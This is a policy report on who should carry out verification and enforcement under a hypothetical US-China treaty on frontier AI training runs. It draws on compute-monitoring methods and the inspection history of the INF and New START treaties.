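# Assigning verification and enforcement duties in international agreements on frontier AI

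## International agreements on frontier AI and the bodies that carry them out

An international agreement on frontier AI sets rules between states for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time and for the training runs that produce them. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, through which an AI system acquires its abilities. The agreement might cap the size of training runs, require governments to report them in advance, or commit its members to slow down. Whatever the rule, someone has to collect the reports, visit the data centres, judge whether a state has broken its promise, and act if it has. Arms control treaties have assigned this kind of work since the 1950s, but in some cases nobody did it, even though it was legally permitted.

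This report uses a hypothetical treaty, called the example agreement, in which the United States and China promise each other to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP in advance and to accept monitoring of it. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual calculations engineers count to measure the size of a run. 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion of them.

### Authority, duty and capacity

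A city ordinance that allows health officers to enter any restaurant kitchen gives them authority, which is legal permission to act. If the ordinance also requires each district's officer to visit a kitchen within five working days of a complaint, that officer has a duty, which is a legal obligation on an identified actor to act when a stated condition occurs. Whether the visit takes place still depends on capacity, meaning the staff, money, access and equipment that the job needs. An officer with two hundred pending complaints and no car lacks the capacity to perform the duty.

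A city with the authority to regulate restaurants can pass an ordinance and hire nobody to enforce it. It can also hire ten officers but let each decide which complaints deserve a visit, in which case a complaint may go unread for a year without anyone breaking a rule. Diners who know about the ordinance will probably assume that somebody checks.

The example agreement can have the same gap. A clause under which "the parties may inspect each other's data centres" authorises inspections but does not require them. If American satellites found a large undeclared data centre in Inner Mongolia, the United States would comply with the agreement whether it asked to visit the site or stayed silent to avoid upsetting a trade negotiation.

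Verification is how parties to an agreement establish whether the others are keeping it. Enforcement is action to stop, reverse or penalise a violation. In a restaurant inspection, checking the fridge with a thermometer is verification, and issuing a fine or closure notice is enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that verification lets countries pursue shared commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them. It does not make anyone comply. A violation can continue even when an inspectorate does its work perfectly, because the power to respond may belong to another body or to none.

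### Four existing bodies

Three international bodies are the most important precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, inspects nuclear plants and audits their stocks of uranium and plutonium to check that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting the material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles and still visit chemical plants. The nuclear test ban organisation (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Its 1996 treaty has never entered into force, so the organisation exists only as a preparatory commission and cannot yet send inspectors to the site of a suspected test.

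The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO mainly verify compliance. Enforcement in serious cases falls to individual states or to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. None of the three bodies has a mandate over AI.

### Treaties, resolutions and pledges

A treaty binds the states that have consented to it. States consent to most large treaties by ratifying them, a formal step that usually follows approval at home. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, explains that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. Such a state need not yet carry out the treaty's provisions. Treaties usually bind companies only indirectly, so a treaty on training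 runs would apply to an AI developer through the national law that its government adopts.

A Security Council resolution can bind every member of the United Nations, including states that took no part in negotiating it, because all members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A paragraph of a resolution normally creates an obligation if the Council "decides" something, but not if it only "urges" or "encourages" it. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a binding resolution.

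A voluntary commitment creates no legal obligation, though breaking it may damage the signatory's reputation. In November 2026 a group of governments, among them Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, joined companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in a French-led declaration, promising more information sharing and early warning of serious AI incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, who objected that the statement provides no regulators and no people to follow up, though he had no objection to its content. In the terms used above, he found duty and capacity missing. The White House accord is also a pledge. Under it, six American companies promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies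 to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It obliges parties to keep activities across the life of AI systems consistent with those values (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) calls it the first binding international treaty on AI.

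The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI was not in force in December 2026. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 21 signatories and only that ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. The United States has signed, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed.

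Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law". The agreement has the form of a binding treaty, and its signatories can already point to it as proof of their support, but the institutions that would put it into effect have not started work.

Ratification would still leave most of frontier AI outside the convention. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although it is to conduct them in line with international law. The convention does not cover national defence, nor does it cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion gets less attention than the security one but may matter more here, because the training runs that the example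 agreement covers happen before release almost by definition.

Hoxtell's interviews with negotiators show that the gaps came from disagreements between the United States and the European Commission. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, reasoning that states such as China could then join only by accepting limits on them. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, so the United States gave up that coverage. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, but gave this up because the United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. The final text requires each party to address the risks from other private actors, but lets it choose whether to do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by "other appropriate measures".

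A Conference of the Parties, a periodic meeting of representatives of the member governments, is responsible for monitoring. It may identify problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes amicably, but Portfolio notes that it is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. Each party must send the conference a report within two years of joining and at intervals afterwards. It must also designate an independent domestic body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. However, the chapter on follow-up creates no international inspectorate and doesn't require anyone to check a government's report against the facts. The conference will write its own rules of procedure within a year of entry into force, so Hoxtell expects the states that ratify first to have a large say in how searching its monitoring becomes.

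### The calls for a slowdown and the Security Council briefing

In September 2026, the demand for international rules came from the AI industry itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI, citing safety, and Sputnik reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. By 22 September, ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) described both Altman and Amodei as having called for a slower pace. Within days, the lawyers Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton responded with *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), which argues that such warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

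A slowdown of this sort has to be verifiable to last. A company or state that slows down alone falls behind those that do not, so each has reason to hold back only while it can see the others doing the same. Amodei's requests to the Security Council on 23 September partly reflect this. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted states to agree never to build biological weapons with AI, to test models against shared standards, to improve how they evaluate systems and verify claims about them, and to tell each other about serious safety incidents. The article mentions no body that would carry out any of these measures.

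The Council had already discussed AI risks in 2023 and 2024. This time the speakers included Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, told the members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (Reuters, in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that governments would need to cooperate.

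The governments disagreed about what should follow. France called for an international framework to regulate the technology, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international work to sharing best practices. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, even as his officials were talking with Beijing about a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents.

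*AI leaders to brief UN*, in The Straits Times, reports that an unnamed European diplomat told Reuters before the meeting that loss of control over AI falls squarely within the Security Council's mandate where it affects international security. This is plausible, since the UN Charter largely leaves it to the Council to decide what threatens the peace, but that authority does not oblige the Council to act on AI in any particular case. The United States and China, the two leading AI developers, could each veto a binding resolution, and press accounts of the briefing mention neither a vote nor a draft resolution.

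### Whether any agreement provides for inspection

On the evidence available in early December 2026, no binding agreement in force provides for international inspection of frontier AI. The official record of the Council of Europe convention shows that it has too few ratifications to enter into force and would not provide for inspectors if it did. The French-led declaration and the White House accord are non-binding pledges.

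One other document could be an exception. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported on 16 July that an agreement on a global AI organisation had been signed. The signing does not establish that the agreement is in force, let alone that the organisation may inspect data centres. Two years after its signature, the European convention had still not entered into force, and there was no sign of when it would. The conclusion above is therefore firm for the convention but more tentative for the new organisation, whose powers depend on its founding agreement.

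Talks on military AI have not produced binding rules either. In November, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to negotiate on autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that arms-producing states including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Because every member of the forum must agree, the countries settled for two more years of work on proposals that may be optional.

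Frontier AI is hard to inspect partly for technical reasons. On 24 November, Shih and colleagues set out three ways to check claims about AI, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They judge that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China will take further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

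## Listing the duties an agreement creates

The outline of the example agreement comes from *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article by Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. His version counts only computation on covered chips, the specialised processors that train large models, and prohibits any run above a set threshold unless it is declared and monitored. Daley does not specify the threshold, so the figure of 10^26 FLOP is illustrative.

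The example agreement does not limit the size of a training run, whereas a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would. A developer may train a model of any size if it reports the run and lets monitors follow it. Each government gets warning of what the other is about to build. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, because announcing its plans would weaken that lead. He treats the two-country setting as a simplification, because other states host relevant chips and cloud services.

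Performing 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A developer would need about a month with 100,000 of these chips, or nine and a half months with 10,000.

### Eight tasks

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The example agreement creates eight tasks, which in order are:

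1. Declare: the laboratory reports the size, site and dates of the run.
2. Register chips: data centre operators list the covered chips they hold and where they are.
3. Monitor use: monitors collect records of what the chips are doing and compare them with the declarations.
4. Inspect: inspectors visit a site when the records do not add up.
5. Assess evidence: technical staff work out what the records, the visit and any intelligence show.
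6. Find a violation: a body with the legal power to do so rules on whether China has broken the agreement.
7. Respond: one or more actors carry out the agreed consequences.
8. Update thresholds: a body revises the 10^26 figure and the list of covered chips.

Assessing evidence and finding a violation are separate duties, because engineers can establish that a data centre used 20 million unexplained chip-hours without having any power to call that a breach. Drafters can easily forget the duty to update the agreement. As algorithms become more efficient, a training run that stays under the threshold may produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover. Daley adds that reasoning models, which use more computation when answering a question, can gain new capabilities without a new training run.

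Research on AI verification covers how to do these tasks in much more detail than who should do them, so people drafting a treaty would have to decide who does each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 20 verification mechanisms but does not address which organisations should carry them out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, and analyses only the mechanisms.

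### The duty table

A duty table lists, for each task, who holds it, what triggers it, when it is due, what resources it needs and who takes over if the holder fails to do it. The first three rows for the example agreement could look like this. The joint technical secretariat is Daley's idea, and the numbers and substitute holders are illustrative.

| Task | Holder | Trigger | Deadline | Resources | Substitute holder |
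|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | The developer, under its national law | It plans a run above 10^26 FLOP, or a smaller run reaches half that size | 30 days before the start; 24 hours for a run already under way | Compliance staff and a secure filing system | The data centre operator or, if that is the same company, the national AI regulator |
| Register chips | The operator of any site with at least 1,000 covered chips | The agreement enters into force; later, chips arrive, move or leave | 90 days for existing chips; 10 days for each change | Serial-number inventories and a national registry | The company that sold or leased the chips |
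| Monitor use | The joint technical secretariat | A site enters the chip register | Comparison of records every 7 days; notice of a mismatch within 24 hours | Sensors, a jointly secured computer cluster and engineers | An auditor that both governments approved in advance |

The developer holds the duty to declare because it knows its own plans, but it may also have the most to gain from keeping quiet. A cloud provider is a good substitute because it can see when one customer uses 50,000 chips for weeks. If the developer owns its data centre, however, it would be its own substitute, so the table then assigns the duty to a regulator. Baker and colleagues observe that a cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its own premises or territory before any international verifier does. If it reports nothing, that could be evidence of complicity.

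Monitoring has a weekly deadline because a developer with 100,000 chips could start and finish an undeclared training run between two monthly reports. Daley warns that a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

Declaring and registering are both forms of self-reporting. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The methods below provide that oversight.

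### What each verification method requires

Baker and colleagues break verification into four subgoals. In the example agreement, a verifier would need to confirm that the Shanghai laboratory described its run accurately, that the run met any conditions attached to it, that no declared data centre was doing undeclared training, and that there were no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so where the verifier is least likely to catch it, so even excellent sensors in declared data centres are of limited use if nobody looks for hidden data centres.

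Chip tracking follows each AI chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it. This is feasible for new chips because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Factory staff would have to record serial numbers, and each later owner would have to report every sale or move. Existing chips are harder to track. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with access to permits and informants could presumably find more.

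*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is unusually specific about who could do the checking. For each method of enforcing American export controls, it lists whether the responsible agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter, or an accredited auditor could perform it, though no system for accrediting these auditors exists yet. On-site inspectors compare the serial numbers in the racks with those on record, so someone must keep an accurate record. BIS has data on cumulative shipments, but its general record-keeping rules do not require chip owners to keep inventory logs.

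Inspectors also have to expect deception. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already left, and one defendant allegedly impersonated a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs and check everyone's credentials against a list submitted in advance.

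A less intrusive way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer trusted servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Someone must run the servers and protect the secret key that each chip uses to sign its replies, because a thief could use the key to make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

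On-site sensors and logs show what the chips in a data centre are doing. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between servers, and analog sensors measure properties such as power draw and temperature. Each government will worry that the other has hidden a transmitter in the devices or tampered with the readings. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides vet a common design, oversee its manufacture and take apart a random sample. Technicians would have to install the devices, possibly one for every chip, and inspectors would have to return to check the seals. The strongest network taps would also require chip companies to redesign proprietary networking hardware.

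Sensor records allow compute accounting, in which a verifier adds up the work a data centre has declared and checks whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a violation. A site with 50,000 H100s has 36 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If declared jobs account for 35 million of them, the remaining million would cover about 1.4% of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is reassuring for one site in one month. But with a measurement error of 5%, 1.8 million chip-hours a month could go undetected at each site, and four sites able to train one model together could complete an entire threshold run within a year undetected. The secretariat would therefore have the further duty of adding up discrepancies across sites and months.

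A verifier can test whether the chips did what the developer claims by re-running samples of the declared work. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation from the copy saved at the start of each, using the declared data and code, and checks whether the result approximately matches the next copy. The developer must keep the copies, data and code, and someone must build a cluster that both sides trust to process them. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and guards the cluster's chips, while the developer's side controls what information leaves the building. A dishonest developer might still be able to fabricate copies that pass, and researchers have not fully solved this problem.

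In hardware attestation, a chip's built-in security features allow only approved software to run, and the chip signs a certificate recording which code and data produced a given model. This offers the most direct view of a computation, but it requires a chip company to build the features securely, a verifier to control or check the approvals, and independent experts to try to break the system. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are robust enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. In an agreement between the United States and China, a verifier also might not trust the company that designed or made the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

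Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Public lists of contributors include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential sources. For a whistleblower programme to work, employees must be able to see what their employer has declared, meet verifiers regularly in person and report without punishment. In the example agreement, both governments would probably have to exempt such reports from their own secrecy laws. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are, since a government could give the prohibited work to a small, closely watched team, which may become easier as AI does more of the engineering.

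National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines them as methods that need little or no access from the suspected state. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100s. A facility just below that limit could therefore complete an undeclared 10^26 FLOP training run in under ten months. Intelligence agencies would have to search for smaller sites by other means and be willing to share what they found. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

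### What is possible today

Baker and colleagues arrange the main methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They supplement the sensor layers with chip tracking and re-runs of declared work. Each layer, if fully implemented, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so several together would provide backup. Technical layers would also make human sources more useful, because a state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers, any of whom might reveal the tampering.

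Nobody has tested the six layers as a whole. Baker and colleagues base the design on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, in a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. They expect the three human layers to provide some assurance at short notice. The three technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

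In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about timing. They rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately and after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for an international goal, but would need the five years to verify rules on computations in data centres, the category that includes the example agreement. They expected only limited verifiability for rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years.

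These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover secret AI work by militaries and intelligence agencies. They think engineers could design and deploy monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused effort, but that new features inside chips would take several years, partly because manufacturers would have to produce enough of the new chips to matter.

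Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about an agreement needed very soon. They agree that most of the technical methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often make up for this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras without new technology. The disagreement with Harack and colleagues is partly about politics, since Scher and Thiergart assume governments are willing to admit inspectors. Counting chips also shows only where they are, not what they are computing. If the example agreement began tomorrow, chip registration could start quickly, but the secretariat would have to rely mainly on inspectors, interviews and intelligence to monitor use.

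Shih and colleagues treat their oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches as complementary, and examine how to turn a general goal into concrete claims that someone can check. "China gives warning of large training runs" is too vague for a monitor to test. A better claim for the example agreement is that the chips at a particular site did no undeclared training above the threshold between two dates. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo likewise asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some verification tools can test only one kind of claim.

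### The trade-off between assurance and secrecy

The most serious objection to this monitoring is that it would help each side spy on the other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in Lamberth and Scharre (2023), identified this problem in arms control generally. A state must reveal information to prove compliance, but that information may help its rival in an arms race or a war.

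Daley argues that AI makes this trade-off worse. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also reveal how fast China can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory trains models. A missile silo is easier to monitor because it is visible from above and has no commercial use, whereas a data centre may use the same chips to train a chatbot and process intelligence data.

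He then describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, leaving its rival less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools can speed up the loop, since an analyst might extract more from stored monitoring data in five years than anyone can today. During the test ban talks of early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government chose its figure based on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

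One reply is that computer science now offers ways to prove a claim about data without revealing the data. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, along with evidence that it used the right program and data. In Harack and colleagues' version, equipment in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that commits the developer to a file's contents without revealing them. The developer later loads the file into a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard. The computers there confirm that the file matches the string, run the tests and release only the outcome. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a related arrangement in which network taps gather the evidence and analysts examine random samples of it in rooms with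 no outside connection.

These techniques already work on a small scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing, a security feature of some recent Nvidia chips, adequate for low-sensitivity computations at limited scale. It thinks extremely sensitive computations would need serious investment in data centre security. States have also managed the risk without cryptography. Baker and colleagues note that host-country escorts accompany nuclear inspectors continuously, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this could make the bases targets.

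Daley accepts that a well-designed protocol can limit what its own output reveals, but it cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining that output with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records. He considers it still conjecture that the separation would hold against a hostile state. The cryptographic reply is therefore strongest for declared data centres, where both sides can control what leaves the building. It helps less with the search for hidden ones, which depends on intelligence gathering that no protocol governs.

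Daley proposes making "filterability" a design requirement. Monitoring channels should separate the compliance result from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants both sides to test candidate systems together before they fix their negotiating positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

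Filterability would add three tasks to the third row of the duty table: testing the sensors for leaks, deleting data on schedule and keeping a log of everything that left each site. If the secretariat did all three, the Shanghai laboratory would have to trust that they had been done properly, so the laboratory or its government would need a right to audit the log.

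## Choosing who monitors and inspects

The Shanghai laboratory would want to audit more or less depending on who employs the people reading its data. American government engineers would worry it more than an international secretariat would. A Chinese regulator would worry it least, but would do little to reassure the US government. Monitoring and inspection could go to the parties themselves, a new treaty body, an existing international organisation, a regional body, national regulators or private auditors. All six types have done comparable work under earlier agreements.

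### What earlier treaties chose

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, counts which kinds of inspector past treaties used. It came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and draws on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, dated 1959 to 2015. The post distinguishes three models. In party inspection, states inspect each other with their own staff. Other treaties create a new organisation to inspect, or delegate the work to an existing one.

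In bilateral treaties, the parties supplied the inspectors in 95% of cases. Inspectors from an institution appeared in 47.4% of multilateral cases and 4.9% of bilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of coordination. Two governments can arrange to visit each other, but a large membership cannot easily organise hundreds of mutual inspections. Governments will also find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

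The post gives percentages without the underlying counts. If every mechanism counts once, only one split of the 99 mechanisms matches both percentages for institutional inspectors: 61 bilateral mechanisms, three of which used such inspectors, and 38 multilateral mechanisms, 18 of which did. The multilateral percentage would then rest on 18 mechanisms, possibly from only a handful of treaties, since one treaty can contribute several. Just over half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, so the precedent for using them is weaker than the post suggests.

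The count also doesn't measure how well different inspectors work. It records what treaties provide for, so a right to inspect counts the same whether a state used it 300 times or never. The data don't include how many violations inspectors found or deterred. Even a comparison of violation rates would be hard to interpret, because rivals who trust each other too little to share a secretariat may insist on sending their own inspectors, and may also be the most likely to cheat.

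### Inspectors from the other side

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors had to be citizens of the state that sent them, and each government could reject names on the other's list.

The hardest site to monitor was a missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city in the Urals. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the work there, the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant by rail in canisters of similar size and weight. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. American inspectors had to tell the sealed missiles apart partly by the length of the second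 stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 20 centimetres longer on the SS-25.

From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gate of the Soviet missile plant and watched its exits day and night, without entering the plant itself. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and used an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and look inside. Soviet officials could not know which ones the Americans would choose, so they risked being caught if they shipped a banned SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

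Soviet inspectors had a matching post at Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They could stop, weigh and measure vehicles above a certain size. The United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so it offered Magna for reciprocity.

The Votkinsk portal was an early example of what Daley calls filterability. The Americans learned whether a banned missile was leaving the plant, but little about how the plant built the legal one. A data centre is harder to monitor from its entrance. Inspectors at the loading dock could count chips arriving and leaving, but they would not see the product of a training run leave, because it is a file sent over a cable.

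Away from the portals, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, and finally 10. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Ambassador Steven Steiner said that the United States carried out 540 inspections over 13 years and the other parties 311. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), issued five days earlier, gives 851 and 540. Since 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures, the fact sheet probably mislabelled its numbers. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994, updated in 1996) lists 452 American inspections and 270 visits by foreign teams, which also fits Steiner's figures.

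Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty prescribed, although the ban itself had no end date. An American team stayed at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. Russia had not used its right to continuous monitoring under START, according to the Arms Control Association. The INF ban continued for another 18 years, but nobody had the duty to inspect under it. It lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

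New START, the later treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed systems. START had allowed more inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that little was lost with the smaller quota, because one visit to a base now covered what had previously taken two types of inspection, and there were fewer than half as many Russian sites to inspect. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,311 notifications, according to State Department figures reported by the news site TribLive.

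Nearly all of those visits took place before March 2020, when both governments stopped inspecting because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They then failed to agree on how to resume. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, saying its own inspectors had difficulty reaching American sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission that November. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, a step the treaty did not provide for, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

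NTI's *New START Fact Sheet* (2021) gives 5 February 2026 as the treaty's end date. By then inspectors had been absent for almost six of its fifteen years. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In November, President Trump wanted a successor that included China, but Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported that Beijing was resisting because its arsenal is much smaller. Writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) says in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such an agreement would not commit any of them to accept inspectors.

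For the example agreement, the strengths of party inspection are that each government would believe its own inspectors and could send its best engineers. It is also fast. INF inspectors started work less than seven months after the treaty was signed, and American teams carried out 115 inspections in the first 90 days. For most short-notice visits, the host had to bring the team to the site within nine hours of learning which site it was. In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete just over 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

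The main weakness of inspection by the parties themselves is the risk to secrets, because the inspectors work for the rival that the laboratory most wants to keep out. Party inspection also depends on the relationship it is supposed to stabilize. New START inspections did not take place during the worst years of American-Russian relations since the Cold War, when a count of warheads would have been most useful.

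### Inspectors from an international organisation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave its verification work to the IAEA, which was already eleven years old. Each member without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors audit the accounts, measure samples, and check the cameras and seals left on earlier visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

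This system concentrates on declared material, and its limits became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had run a nuclear weapons programme partly on sites the IAEA already visited. The agency's members responded in 1997 with an additional protocol. States that accept it report more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

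Delegating to an existing organisation saves time because it already has staff, laboratories, legal immunities and member states used to receiving its inspectors. But its methods may not suit AI well. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb. A large AI developer could finish an undeclared training run above the agreed threshold in that time.

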